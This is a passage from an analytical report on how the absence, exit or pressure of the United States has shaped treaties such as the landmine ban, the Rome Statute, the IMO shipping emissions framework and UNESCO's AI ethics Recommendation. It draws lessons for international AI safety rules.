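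American policy long gave him support. The United States has not used anti-personnel mines on a large scale since the 1991 Gulf War, and it became the largest donor to mine clearance. Clinton set a goal of joining the treaty by 2006 if the armed forces could find alternatives. President George W. Bush dropped the goal in 2004 but promised to give up mines that never deactivate themselves. In 2014 President Barack Obama banned the use of anti-personnel mines outside Korea and ordered the destruction of stocks not needed for Korea's defence. The United States had thus adopted most of the treaty's rules, but with the exception for Korea that the Oslo conference had refused.

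The treaty does not explain all of this. The United States stopped exporting the mines in 1992, five years before Oslo, and had last made major use of them even earlier. The campaign that produced the treaty was also influencing Congress directly. Bower's argument is more convincing for the years after 2004, when the government had renounced membership but kept narrowing its own use of the mines.

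Voluntary restraint has since proved easy for a government to undo. The first Trump administration lifted the geographical limit in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In November 2024 President Joe Biden nevertheless approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which is a party to the treaty. In December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered an end to Biden's limits by memorandum. A party to the treaty would have had to give notice of withdrawal and wait six months to do the same.

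Members have begun to leave as well. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. Ukraine could not leave while it was at war, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no clause allowing suspension. These countries acted because of Russia, which never joined and has laid mines widely in Ukraine. American membership would hardly have kept them in, since the absence of the United States, an ally, had done them little harm for a quarter of a century. Russia's absence became intolerable to them when Russia, a likely enemy, went to war next door.

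The strict text may have made their departure more likely, because a government that wanted mines on one border had to leave the whole treaty. Finland had stayed out until 2012 for much the same reason the United States gave about Korea. If the Oslo conference had allowed an exception for exposed frontiers, these countries might have stayed in the treaty with limited rights to use mines. But many others might have claimed the exception too, and the ban would have stigmatised the weapon less.

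### A nuclear ban without nuclear states

In July 2017 a UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to attend, cast the vote against.

The text is about as strict as possible. It bans making, owning, testing and using nuclear weapons, and letting another country station them on one's territory. Delegates added a ban on threatening to use them, which the first draft lacked. The United States, Britain and France announced on the day of adoption that they did not intend "to sign, ratify or ever become party to it", so a milder text would have gained the supporters nothing.

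The treaty took effect in January 2021, but it covers no existing warheads, so by the seven-state model's rough measure it has no direct effect. Its supporters hope it will work indirectly, as Bower describes for landmines. So far no nuclear-armed state has changed its arsenal because of it. The landmine ban had an easier task, since armies regarded anti-personnel mines as useful but replaceable, while nuclear-armed governments consider their weapons the basis of their security.

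The absence of the nuclear states also kept the drafters from designing inspections, though they could still ban the weapons. Checking that a state has dismantled every warhead requires knowledge held mostly by the governments that stayed away. The treaty lets a nuclear-armed country join first and disarm afterwards, but it does not name the "competent international authority" that would supervise the disarmament.

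### A pandemic treaty that hardly moved

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization (WHO) and to stop negotiating its Pandemic Agreement. The other members finished the text in April. A committee of the World Health Assembly approved it on 19 May by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it the next day.

Under the central bargain, countries share samples and genetic data on dangerous germs, and participating drug companies aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of the vaccines, medicines and tests they make during a pandemic, at least half of it free. The Assembly left the details to an annex, and the agreement could not open for signature until members had adopted the annex.

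The Americans left when the talks were nearly over, and the text did not become noticeably stricter. Any change would most likely have appeared in the terms on technology transfer, where developing countries wanted firmer duties and the United States had resisted them. The final agreement still describes transfer as willing and on mutually agreed terms. Germany, Switzerland, Britain and Japan, which also have large drug companies, were still negotiating. The clause resembles the one that replaced compulsory transfer in the seabed agreement, and the same group of countries had reason to want it.

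The members also kept a clause stating that the agreement gives the WHO no authority to order lockdowns, vaccinations or changes to national law. American critics had demanded such assurances, but so had politicians elsewhere, and the clause was in the draft before Trump's order. It is therefore weak evidence that the members rewrote the text to win the United States back. The vote came only four months after the American departure, which left little time to rewrite the agreement for the United States or to harden it in its absence.

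### When members rewrite and when they harden

The strongest reason to rewrite a treaty for absent states is that it cannot work without them. A seabed mining authority needs miners and someone to pay its costs, whereas a landmine ban has most of its effect inside the countries that join. But needing the absent states does not always lead to a rewrite. The nuclear weapons ban depends on them more than any of the other treaties do, yet its supporters made it as strict as they could because no version worth having would have brought those states in.

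Members must therefore also believe that a concession will persuade the absent state to join, which is easier when that state has objected to specific clauses than when it rejects the whole idea. The Group of 77 had a list of objections and could ask for ratifications in return for addressing them. A state that wants better terms should name them and keep attending the talks where others might grant them. The United States did both in the seabed talks after 1990, although it never ratified the convention.

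The concession must also leave the treaty able to serve its purpose. The seabed could remain the common heritage of mankind without a limit on nickel production, but exempting every tense border would have defeated the purpose of the mine ban. AI safety rules may often resemble the mine ban, because the activity a state wants exempted is likely to be the one that worries other states.

A single state, even the largest, has much less leverage than a group. The industrial countries that stayed outside the Law of the Sea Convention had most of the money and expertise, and their shared objections shaped the new text on seabed mining. The United States was isolated from most of its closest allies at the Oslo landmine negotiations. It lost little by leaving the pandemic treaty talks because its former partners stayed and protected many of its interests, but it could not be sure that their interests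 would continue to match its own.

Rewriting also takes time. The seabed negotiators took twelve years after the American refusal to reach the new agreement, and they could wait that long because nobody was ready to mine. When a rule covers something that is already happening, its supporters have to decide sooner whether to go ahead with the members they have.

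## Pressure from outside: the International Criminal Court and shipping emissions

At the Oslo landmine talks, the United States stated its terms, failed to get them and let the other governments go ahead. It opposed the International Criminal Court more actively. After losing the main arguments over the Court's treaty in 1998, it pressed other governments to promise never to hand over an American, and it later imposed sanctions on the Court's judges and prosecutors. In 2025 it threatened countries that supported a charge on greenhouse gas emissions from ships.

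The Court's treaty was already complete when the pressure began, and the pressure has hardly changed its text. The shipping rules still needed a final vote, which governments have postponed twice since the threats began. They have also agreed on a weaker outline.

### Gains and losses in Rome

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and, since 2018, aggression. Governments negotiated its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, over five weeks in the summer of 1998. The Clinton administration wanted such a court, but it had troops in dozens of countries and did not want the court to try Americans without American consent.

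| American aim | Result in the Statute |
|---|---|
| National courts come first | Obtained. The Court may act only if the state concerned is unwilling or genuinely unable to do so, and a state can ask the prosecutor to step aside early on |
| Precise definitions of crimes | Mostly obtained, in a separate document called the Elements of Crimes |
| Security Council control over cases | Lost. The Council can only suspend a case, for twelve months at a time |
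| A prosecutor who cannot open investigations alone | Partly obtained. The prosecutor needs the approval of a panel of judges, but not of any government |
| Immunity for nationals of non-parties | Lost |

The dispute over the Security Council was about whether the Court could proceed if the Council did nothing. Under a 1994 draft by the UN's International Law Commission, the Court would have needed the Council's agreement to start a case about a conflict the Council was already handling, so any permanent member could have blocked the case with a veto. Under a compromise from Singapore, the Court may now proceed unless the Council votes to suspend the case, and any permanent member can veto the suspension.

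The United States cared most about immunity for its soldiers and officials. Under Article 12, the Court can act if either the accused person's country or the country where the crime took place is a party. It therefore has jurisdiction over an American soldier accused of a war crime in a member country. On the last day of the conference, the American delegation proposed to exempt officials of non-parties acting on duty, unless their government consented. Norway moved that the conference take no action on the proposal and won by 113 votes to 17, with 25 abstentions. Delegates then adopted the Statute by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. The conference kept no record of how each state voted, but the United States, China and Israel said they had voted against it.

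The United States kept negotiating after voting against the treaty. A preparatory commission open to non-signatories drafted the Court's detailed rules, and American lawyers submitted a full draft of the Elements of Crimes. For an attack that harms civilians, the agreed text requires that the attacker knew the harm would be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. Under a footnote, judges must assess this on the information the attacker had at the time, which is important to an officer ordering an air strike. The commission agreed on the Elements by consensus in June 2000, and the Court's members approved them in September 2002, after Washington had renounced the treaty. The members kept the clauses they had written for the United States even though it stayed out, as had happened with the League's Covenant.

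President Clinton signed the Statute on 31 December 2000, the last possible day, but advised against ratifying it until other governments had met American concerns. He argued that signing would put the United States "in a position to influence the evolution of the court". In May 2002 the Bush administration told the UN that it did not intend to join and that the signature created no legal obligations.

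### One hundred promises

In August 2002 President Bush signed the American Service-Members' Protection Act. It barred most cooperation with the Court, authorised the president to use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free Americans in its custody, and cut off military aid to its members. NATO countries and some other allies were exempt from the aid cutoff, and other members could keep their aid by promising not to surrender Americans to the Court.

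American diplomats collected these promises in bilateral immunity agreements. They relied on Article 98 of the Statute, which stops the Court from requesting a surrender that would break certain agreements between the state holding a suspect and the state that sent that person. The European Union objected that the article covered only people on official missions, but many of the agreements covered every American. About one hundred governments signed anyway, and more than fifty publicly refused. In July 2003 Washington suspended military aid to 35 countries.

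In terms of the seven-state model, the agreements reduced the treaty's coverage without making it less strict. The definitions and procedures stayed the same, but the Court could obtain an American suspect from fewer countries. In *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?* (2007), the political scientist Judith Kelley found that governments that valued the Court and the rule of law were more likely to refuse to sign, even when they lost something by refusing. The promises therefore came disproportionately from governments that were already less likely to help the Court against the United States.

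Washington also used the Security Council. On 30 June 2002 it vetoed an extension of the UN mission in Bosnia, and on 12 July the Council unanimously passed resolution 1422, which asked the Court not to pursue peacekeepers from non-party states for twelve months. The Council renewed the request in June 2003 as resolution 1487, with France, Germany and Syria abstaining. In 2004, weeks after photographs showed American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, Secretary-General Kofi Annan urged the Council not to renew it again. The United States could not find the nine votes it needed and dropped its draft, so the exemption lapsed. If the Rome conference had kept the 1994 draft's provision for Council control, the United States could have blocked many such cases with its veto alone, without needing a new majority every year.

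The United States later obtained narrower exemptions by bargaining over particular cases. When the Security Council referred Darfur to the Court in 2005, it abstained in return for a clause shielding peacekeepers sent by non-party states other than Sudan. The 2011 Libya referral, which the United States supported, contained a similar clause.

The aid cuts hurt American interests too. General Bantz Craddock, who commanded American forces in Latin America, told Congress that because of the cuts the United States was losing its contacts with the region's armies and leaving room for China. In 2006 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice compared some of the cuts to "shooting ourselves in the foot". Congress removed the limits on military training that year and those on military financing in 2008.

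### An observer in Kampala

The Rome Statute listed aggression as a crime but left its definition to a later conference. The Bush administration stayed away from the working group that wrote the definition. The group finished in February 2009. The Obama administration began attending meetings of the court's members as an observer that November and sent a large delegation to the review conference in Kampala, Uganda, in June 2010. Observers could speak and circulate proposals but could not vote or block consensus.

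The Americans came too late to change the definition. They wanted an assurance that force used to stop mass atrocities would not count as aggression, and the members refused. But the conference accepted some American wording in a list of interpretive understandings. Under one of these, judges were to consider the gravity and consequences of each use of force.

The conditions for trying the crime of aggression were still open, and the United States, as a non-party, received the immunity it had failed to get for war crimes. Article 15 *bis*(5) bars the Court from trying aggression by a non-party's nationals or on its territory, unless the Security Council refers the case.

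The Court's members had their own reasons to exempt non-members. They had agreed that a member could opt out of the Court's jurisdiction over aggression by filing a declaration, and it would have been awkward to hold non-members to a rule that members could decline. Russia and China, which were also non-members, stood to benefit from the exemption. Britain and France had wanted the Security Council to control all aggression cases, and when they failed to get that, they had strong reason to limit the Court in other ways.

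Events in 2017 support this explanation. When members met in New York to activate the Court's jurisdiction over aggression, Britain, France, Japan, Canada and a few others insisted on exempting any member that had not ratified the new rules, and succeeded. Most of those countries had no American troops to protect. The American delegation in Kampala probably made it easier for members to agree on the exemption for non-parties, but they might well have adopted something similar without the delegation.

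The exemption also protects American rivals. Russia is not a party, so the Court cannot try Russian leaders for aggression against Ukraine without a referral from the UN Security Council, which Russia would veto. In June 2025 Ukraine and the Council of Europe agreed to create a separate tribunal for that crime.

The members reviewed the aggression amendments in New York in July 2025. Germany, Vanuatu and three other countries proposed to remove the exemption and give the Court the same jurisdiction over aggression as over the other crimes it tries. A small group of members, including Britain and France, resisted, and the meeting agreed only to return to the question in 2029. The American legal adviser used the session to demand that the Court drop its cases against Americans and Israelis. The American threat may have strengthened the group's opposition, but they had taken the same view in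 2017.

### Sanctions on judges and prosecutors

In March 2020 the Court's appeals judges allowed an investigation in Afghanistan, a member country, that covered alleged torture by American soldiers and intelligence officers. The first Trump administration sanctioned the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, and a colleague that September. President Biden lifted the sanctions in April 2021. Five months later Bensouda's successor, Karim Khan, said he would focus on the Taliban and Islamic State and give less priority to the allegations against Americans. Khan cited limited resources, which was a plausible reason after the Taliban's return to power, but it is equally plausible that he wanted to avoid another fight with Washington.

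The second Trump administration went much further after the Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister. By the start of 2026 it had sanctioned eight judges and three prosecutors, including Khan. It added the last two judges in December 2025, days after they helped reject an Israeli legal challenge.

That month an American official told Reuters that Washington also wanted the members to amend the Statute so that the Court could never investigate Trump or his senior officials. This was a direct attempt to rewrite a treaty from outside, which the amendment procedure makes very hard. Two-thirds of the members would have to adopt the amendment, and seven-eighths, or about 110 countries, would have to ratify it. Sanctions can frighten a judge or a bank quickly, but getting that many ratifications would take much longer.

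The sanctions can still make the Court's work very difficult, because it depends on American companies. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the Court, described losing access to American online services and payment cards. In late 2025 the Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product. An international AI testing body that ran on American cloud services or chips would be vulnerable in the same way.

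### The walkout from the shipping talks

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, can make binding rules for merchant ships, which emit about 3% of the world's greenhouse gases. According to *Trump officials go all out to block carbon tax on shipping* (Schonhardt, 2025), amendments need a two-thirds vote of the countries present. They then bind every country that does not opt out in the following months. In 2023 the members, including the United States, agreed to aim for net-zero emissions by about 2050.

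To meet that goal, negotiators drafted the Net-Zero Framework, which would limit emissions per unit of energy from ships' fuel. *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero* (Gabbatiss, 2025) describes its two limits. The easier one would require cuts of 4% in 2028 and 30% in 2035, and the harder one would require 17% and 43%. Shipowners who miss the easier limit would pay $380 a tonne on the excess, and those who miss only the harder one would pay $100 a tonne. Researchers at University College London (UCL) expected this to raise $11–12 billion a year at first, to fund cleaner fuels and help poorer countries.

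The American delegation left the IMO talks on shipping emissions in April 2025, midway through the week of the vote. In a diplomatic note, the United States urged other governments to reconsider and warned of "reciprocal measures" to offset any fees on American ships, according to MarineLink's *US Withdraws From Carbon Talks on Shipping, Urges Others to Follow* (2025). The United States remained a member of the IMO. That Friday, the remaining delegations approved the framework by 63 votes to 16, with about 25 abstentions.

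An American vote against would not have changed the result, because 63 to 17 is still well above two-thirds. Transport Topics' *US Exits Talks on Carbon Cutting Goal for Ships* notes that the United States also has a fairly small merchant fleet. The IMO relies on flag states, the countries where ships are registered, to enforce its pollution rules, so it needs Liberia or Panama more than it needs the United States.

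The walkout did not produce a stricter text either. More than sixty countries had favoured a charge on every tonne of emissions, and according to one analysis that Gabbatiss cites, they probably had the votes to pass it. But the chairman, hoping for wider agreement, had dropped the idea from the draft at the start of the meeting, before the Americans left. Many opponents remained, including a group led by Saudi Arabia that wanted to start with cuts of 1.9% and 3.2%, whereas the Pacific islands wanted 16% and 100%. The final figures fell roughly in the middle of the proposals, and UCL estimated that they would achieve only half the emissions cut in the IMO's minimum goal for 2030. In the seven-state model, the ceiling rose when the leading state left because no other state was as reluctant, but in London Saudi Arabia was as reluctant as the United States.

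### Threats and the October vote

The approach changed in August, when four members of Trump's cabinet called the framework a "global carbon tax" and told other IMO members that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate" if it passed (Rubio, Lutnick et al., 2025, *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*). By October the threatened penalties included tariffs, port fees, visa limits for ships' crews and sanctions on officials.

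*US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules* (Mathiesen, Gavin and colleagues, 2025) cites eight European envoys, officials and observers who said that national delegates had reported being personally threatened. One official spoke of summonses to the American embassy in London and of relatives who might lose their visas.

American delegates also returned to the talks and proposed that the framework take effect only after enough governments had confirmed their support in writing, which would have given Washington several more months to lobby them. But on 17 October, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year, and won by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero* lists China, India and Kenya among the countries that had approved the framework in April but now voted for delay. Greece and Cyprus,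 two large shipping nations, broke with the rest of the European Union and abstained.

The voting rules favoured the opponents, because adjournment needed only a simple majority while adoption would have needed two-thirds. If the 106 countries that took a side had split the same way on adoption, the framework would have fallen 22 votes short. But some of the 57 that voted to adjourn only wanted more time. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* notes that many countries that had not declared a position voted for the delay. A narrow win might not have lasted either, because, according to the same article, states with over half of registered tonnage could have overturned an adoption by objecting in writing.

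UCL's researchers took the change in positions since April as evidence that the threats had worked, according to India Shipping News' *Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed*. That is probably right for many small states and flag states, which were the main targets. It is less convincing for China, which had fought American tariffs all year. Some poorer countries also had other worries. Delegates from Dominica and Papua New Guinea told Dialogue Earth that they feared higher import prices and did not know how the IMO would share out the money. UCL had estimated that transport costs could rise by about 5% in 2028 and at least 20% by 2035.

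Several things changed between April and October, so comparing the two votes does not isolate the effect of the American threats. In April the Americans had left and had made only a vague threat about fees on their own ships. In October they were present and voting, and they had told other governments exactly what penalties they might face for supporting the framework. Saudi Arabia had also had six more months to organise the opposition. But one extra American vote cannot explain the change from 63–16 to 49–57, so the threats very likely affected the result more than American attendance did. They worked because they reached governments that had votes, ships and something to lose in American ports.

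### The framework in 2026

The effect had partly worn off by the next main session, in April and May 2026, when 59 countries accepted the framework as the basis for further work. In *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework*, UCL's Shipping and Oceans Research Group (2026) counted five countries that had voted for the delay and now backed the framework, along with ten that had previously abstained or taken no position. Only two moved the other way. A rival proposal from Argentina and others, with no emissions price, had 24 supporters, and one from Japan had seven. Schuler (2026) reports in *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* that the State Department still claimed success, because the members had agreed to keep discussing the alternatives.

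The framework also survived a round of talks in September largely intact, according to Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*. In November, Laura DiBella, who chairs the US Federal Maritime Commission, said the framework could "never be enforced", according to Ship & Bunker's *US Says IMO Net-Zero Framework "Cannot Be Adopted, Will Never Be Enforced"* (2026). But she backed further talks and set out four conditions for a replacement, one of which was that the rules accept natural gas and all biofuels. The table compares the other three and her preferred timetable with the outline that IMO members approved in early December.

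| Subject | Framework of April 2025 | American terms, November 2026 | Outline of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Two tiers | One target, with a review by 2035 | One curve that later splits into two |
| Payments | $100 or $380 a tonne on the excess | None that are mandatory | Owners could invest in clean shipping projects instead; a charge remains possible |
| Money | An IMO fund | No IMO fund | Undecided |
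| Timetable | In force in 2027, limits from 2028 | Legal text in early 2027 | New text in April 2027, in force in 2029, limits from 2030 |

Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) traces the investment option to a group of countries that included Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Shipowners could earn a return on the projects they invest in, so they might profit from missing their targets. The outline does not set the size of the cuts, and Tonga warned that it only postponed the main disputes until the next session.

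The United States had meanwhile renewed its threats. DiBella told the Financial Times that she had warned major flag states of consequences worth "billions of dollars" if they backed the original framework, according to MarineLink's *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal* (2026). The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, gave a different reason for not holding a vote. He argued that forcing a decision at the expense of unity would make the detailed rules harder to write and apply, according to *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026). The two reasons are compatible, since the threats were one cause of the disunity.

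The outline gives the United States some of what it wanted, but the members have not yet agreed to a legal text. They plan a one-day session on 8 April 2027 and could resume the adjourned adoption meeting that October, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). Washington has gained time, but its influence on the text is hard to separate from that of Saudi Arabia and the other oil producers, which were already seeking weak rules before the American campaign began.

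### What the pressure cost

India Shipping News' *US fails to block world's first global carbon price, but adoption delayed* reports that many delegates from developing countries called the American methods "bullying". Resentment does the United States little harm if it changes nobody's vote, and in December 2026 it did not produce a majority willing to force the issue. But it may have contributed to the recovery in support that spring. IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee "back on track" towards consensus* (2026) quotes Dominguez as saying after the spring session that the members had "to rebuild trust". ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports that Simon Kofe, a minister from Tuvalu, said in December that his country might take the matter to the International Court of Justice.

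Blocking a global rule also leaves regional rules in place. The European Union already regulates ships' emissions, and UCL expected the delay to prolong the EU's rules and encourage other regions to follow. Gabon introduced its own levy in July 2025. The United States has no vote on European or African shipping rules. Before the October vote, shipping associations had warned that failure to adopt the global rule would bring a patchwork of rules and higher costs, which American exporters would bear along with everyone else.

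Washington can also threaten the countries that write regional rules. Liberia, which has about 17% of the world fleet on its register, reportedly planned a levy of $25 a tonne from March 2026, then denied that it would ever impose one. The European Union is much harder to intimidate. Its members, apart from Greece and Cyprus, voted against the adjournment in October 2025 despite the threats to their delegates.

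## Leaving and coming back: UNESCO and the record of withdrawals

The United States stayed in the IMO while it fought the shipping rules, but it is due to leave UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, on 31 December 2026. This will be its third departure in 42 years. It rejoined after both earlier departures, so its objections when it left can be compared with what had changed by the time it returned. During its second absence, UNESCO's members negotiated the first worldwide text on the ethics of AI.

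| | First exit | Second exit | Third exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | December 1983 | October 2017 | July 2025 |
| Departure | End of 1984 | End of 2018 | End of 2026 |
| Main complaints | Press policy, political resolutions, a growing budget | Bias against Israel, unpaid dues, slow reform | Palestine's membership, social and cultural causes, the UN's development goals |
| Return | October 2003 | July 2023 | |

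### The quarrel over world news

In the 1970s developing countries complained that a handful of Western news agencies decided what the world read about them. They asked UNESCO to promote a "New World Information and Communication Order", a loose programme ranging from training for reporters to codes of conduct for the press. The Soviet Union supported it. Western governments and newspapers feared that it would give states an excuse to license journalists. A UNESCO commission under the Irish statesman Seán MacBride opposed licensing in 1980, but the fear persisted.

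The Reagan administration gave notice on 28 December 1983 that the United States would leave UNESCO. It accused the organization of hostility to a free press and free markets, of politicizing unrelated subjects, and of spending too much under its director-general, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow of Senegal. A withdrawal takes effect at the end of the year after the notice, so the late December date gave UNESCO almost as little time to respond as the rules allowed. The United States left at the end of 1984, and Britain and Singapore followed a year later. The United States had paid a quarter of the regular budget and Britain about a twentieth.

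UNESCO's members had begun to make concessions before the United States gave notice that it would withdraw. At their conference that autumn they described the new order as an evolving process, wording that committed nobody to particular rules, and the American delegation reported that the meeting had gone better than earlier ones. Arguing from inside was therefore producing some results when the United States decided to leave.

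### What the first exit changed

The only effect that clearly came from the exit was the loss of money, which forced UNESCO to cut staff and programmes. The policy changes came later, after Federico Mayor replaced M'Bow in November 1987. In 1989, the members adopted a communication strategy based on press freedom and the free flow of information, and UNESCO in effect dropped the new order.

Mayor became director-general partly because of the exit. M'Bow wanted a third term, and some of the remaining Western members hinted that they might leave too if he got one. Two large contributors had already left, so the other members had to take the hint seriously.

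The end of the Cold War was a cause less tied to the American withdrawal. Under Mikhail Gorbachev the Soviet Union was loosening its own censorship and had little reason to keep fighting for the new order. Developing countries were also seeking settlements elsewhere. The Group of 77 offered in August 1989 to reopen the seabed mining rules, three months before UNESCO changed its press policy. The United States was outside in both cases, so the timing cannot prove that developing countries would have given way had it stayed. The exit probably hastened M'Bow's departure. It mattered less to the press policy, which would have been hard to sustain without Soviet support.

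The United States stayed out for another fourteen years after the new policy. Britain returned in July 1997, two months after a Labour government took office. President George W. Bush announced the American return in September 2002, in the General Assembly speech in which he demanded action against Iraq. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) recounts that the United States acknowledged UNESCO's budget cuts and better hiring practices, but also wanted support for the Iraq war and the wider campaign against terrorism. UNESCO's reforms made returning easier to defend, but domestic politics largely determined the timing.

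Membership did not give the United States much control either. In October 2005 UNESCO's members voted 148 to 2 to adopt a convention on cultural diversity, which affirmed governments' right to protect and subsidise their own films, music and books. Only Israel joined the United States in opposing it. American delegates had attended as full members throughout the two years of drafting, but a state whose position has so little support loses a majority vote whether or not it attends.

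### An automatic threat that failed

American laws passed in 1990 and 1994 forbid the government from funding any UN agency that admits Palestine as a full member. In October 2011 UNESCO's members admitted Palestine anyway, by 107 votes to 14. The Obama administration wanted to stay in UNESCO but had to stop paying. According to NE Global's *United States to again withdraw from UNESCO* (2025), the American contribution had been about 22% of UNESCO's budget.

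The US threat to stop funding UNESCO if it admitted Palestine was about as credible as a threat can be, because Congress had written it into law and given the president no discretion. It failed because most members cared more about admitting Palestine than about the money, and because the law left them nothing to negotiate. UNESCO cut its planned spending for 2014–15 from $653 million to $507 million.

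The United States lost its vote in the General Conference, UNESCO's full assembly, in 2013 because it had not paid its dues. It could still vote on the smaller Executive Board, and the other members re-elected it to that board in 2015. They evidently wanted to keep the United States involved, but not enough to reverse their decision to admit Palestine.

The first Trump administration gave notice in October 2017, and the United States left UNESCO at the end of 2018, together with Israel. The administration asked to remain as a non-member observer and contribute its views and expertise, according to VOA's *A New Day at the UN*. A new director-general, Audrey Azoulay of France, began reforms in 2018. The French Foreign Ministry's *United Nations* (2025) credits these reforms with strengthening consensus among members, but France is not a neutral judge of a French director-general.

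Palestine was still a member when the United States returned in 2023, but Congress had changed American law in December 2022 to let the government pay UNESCO again. The Biden administration cited improvements in UNESCO's management and finances. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, it also wanted a seat where members set global standards, so that China would not gain influence while the United States was absent. By then, China had become the largest contributor to UNESCO's regular budget.

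Zhuang wrote in the South China Morning Post that observers expected the United States and China to compete at UNESCO over global rules for AI. The members accepted the American return by 132 votes to 10, with China voting against. China's vote suggests that Beijing saw some advantage in keeping the United States out, though it may also have been an easy way to annoy Washington.

### What the AI Recommendation contains

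By the time the United States returned, UNESCO had already finished its main text on AI. All 193 members adopted it in November 2021. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) sets out four values, ten principles and eleven areas of policy, which range from data and health to gender and the environment. It binds nobody, but some of its advice is quite specific:

- Governments should introduce impact assessments that identify the risks of AI systems.
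- Developers should broadly test systems that could threaten human rights before they release them.
- International bodies should write standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency".
- People should not, as a rule, cede life and death decisions to AI systems.
- Governments should not give AI systems legal personality.

UNESCO also promised to help governments measure how ready they are to apply the text, and dozens have since used its method. A country without an AI industry may well use it to draft its first AI policy, so a voluntary text can still influence law.

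UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records 102 member states and 49 observers at the negotiations, including two non-member states, the Holy See and the United States. Twenty-four independent experts had written a draft, and 48 member states and two observers sent written comments on it. Between the two formal sessions, in April and June 2021, delegates spent more than 40 hours discussing over 300 proposed amendments to 108 paragraphs. They worked by consensus. As an observer, the United States could speak but could not hold up agreement as a member could.

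The table compares UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) with the adopted text. The last column shows who the rapporteur's report links to each change.

| Subject | Draft of September 2020 | Text of November 2021 | Who sought the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Members should apply the provisions | Members should apply them "on a voluntary basis" | Russia |
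| Surveillance | Nothing in the paragraph on choosing AI methods | No use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance | Not recorded |
| Testing | Nothing in the paragraph on oversight | Broad testing of risky systems before release | Not recorded |
| Automated decisions | People have a right to know about them | People "should be fully informed" | Some members, unnamed |
| Help for poorer countries | An "obligation of solidarity" | A "responsibility of solidarity" | Not recorded |
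| National AI strategies | Not only national and commercial interests should guide them | Ethical principles should guide them | Not recorded |

### Did American absence change a clause?

The record contains no evidence linking any clause to the American absence. Several of the changes would have suited a country with large AI companies, but Britain, Japan and Singapore had similar interests and took part. The United States may also have asked for some of the changes itself, since the report does not identify the two observers that sent comments.

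The sentence most likely to have survived because the United States was absent concerns transparency. It says that companies "may" have to share code or datasets where there is a serious threat to human rights. American trade negotiators usually resist forced disclosure of source code, so an American delegation with a member's rights might have fought this sentence. Singapore objected that it could infringe privacy and intellectual property and weaken cybersecurity, but the others kept it. However, the sentence was already in the 2020 draft and "may" makes it mild, so American absence at most saved it from deletion.

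Iran wanted the text to condemn "unilateral coercive measures", the usual UN phrase for sanctions, which the United States uses more than any other country. Most members refused because sanctions lay outside UNESCO's mandate, and Iran got only the words "including through multilateralism" in the preamble. Other governments kept out a clause aimed at the United States in its absence, much as its former partners protected its interests in the Pandemic Agreement.

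As in the shipping talks, American absence was unlikely to make the text much stricter, because other reluctant countries took part. Russia objected to the wording on gender, the impact assessments and the monitoring of members, and Iran and Russia together tried to delete a reference to the precedence of human rights. The majority resisted most of these efforts, partly because the text was voluntary and so required little of them.

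The sentence on surveillance is some evidence against the claim that China shapes the rules when the United States stays away. Critics of social scoring usually have China in mind, yet China, a full member and the largest financial contributor, joined the consensus. Global Partners Digital, a group that followed the talks, welcomed the sentence in *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021) and noted that it matched European Union efforts to ban such systems. The rapporteur's report never mentions China, but it mostly names governments that asked to have an objection recorded, so China could have been influential without appearing in it. China may also have accepted the sentence because it could deny that the words described its own practice.

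### The exit due in December 2026

In July 2025, the U.S. State Department (2025) justified the third exit by citing Palestine's membership and UNESCO's focus on the UN's development goals, which it called "a globalist, ideological agenda for international development". *Here We Go Again* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2025) points out that both Democratic and Republican administrations have opposed the admission of Palestine. The Biden administration shared that objection but still rejoined, so the objection alone does not explain why the United States leaves.

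The statement did not mention AI, even though the argument about Chinese influence was no weaker in 2025 than two years earlier. The two administrations disagreed about the value of a seat at UNESCO. Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* (2025) warns that the United States will miss fast-moving discussions of education, culture and science. The AI Recommendation stays in place regardless of US membership, but from January Washington will have no vote on revising it or on UNESCO's budget for helping other governments apply it.

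### Nearly five hundred exits

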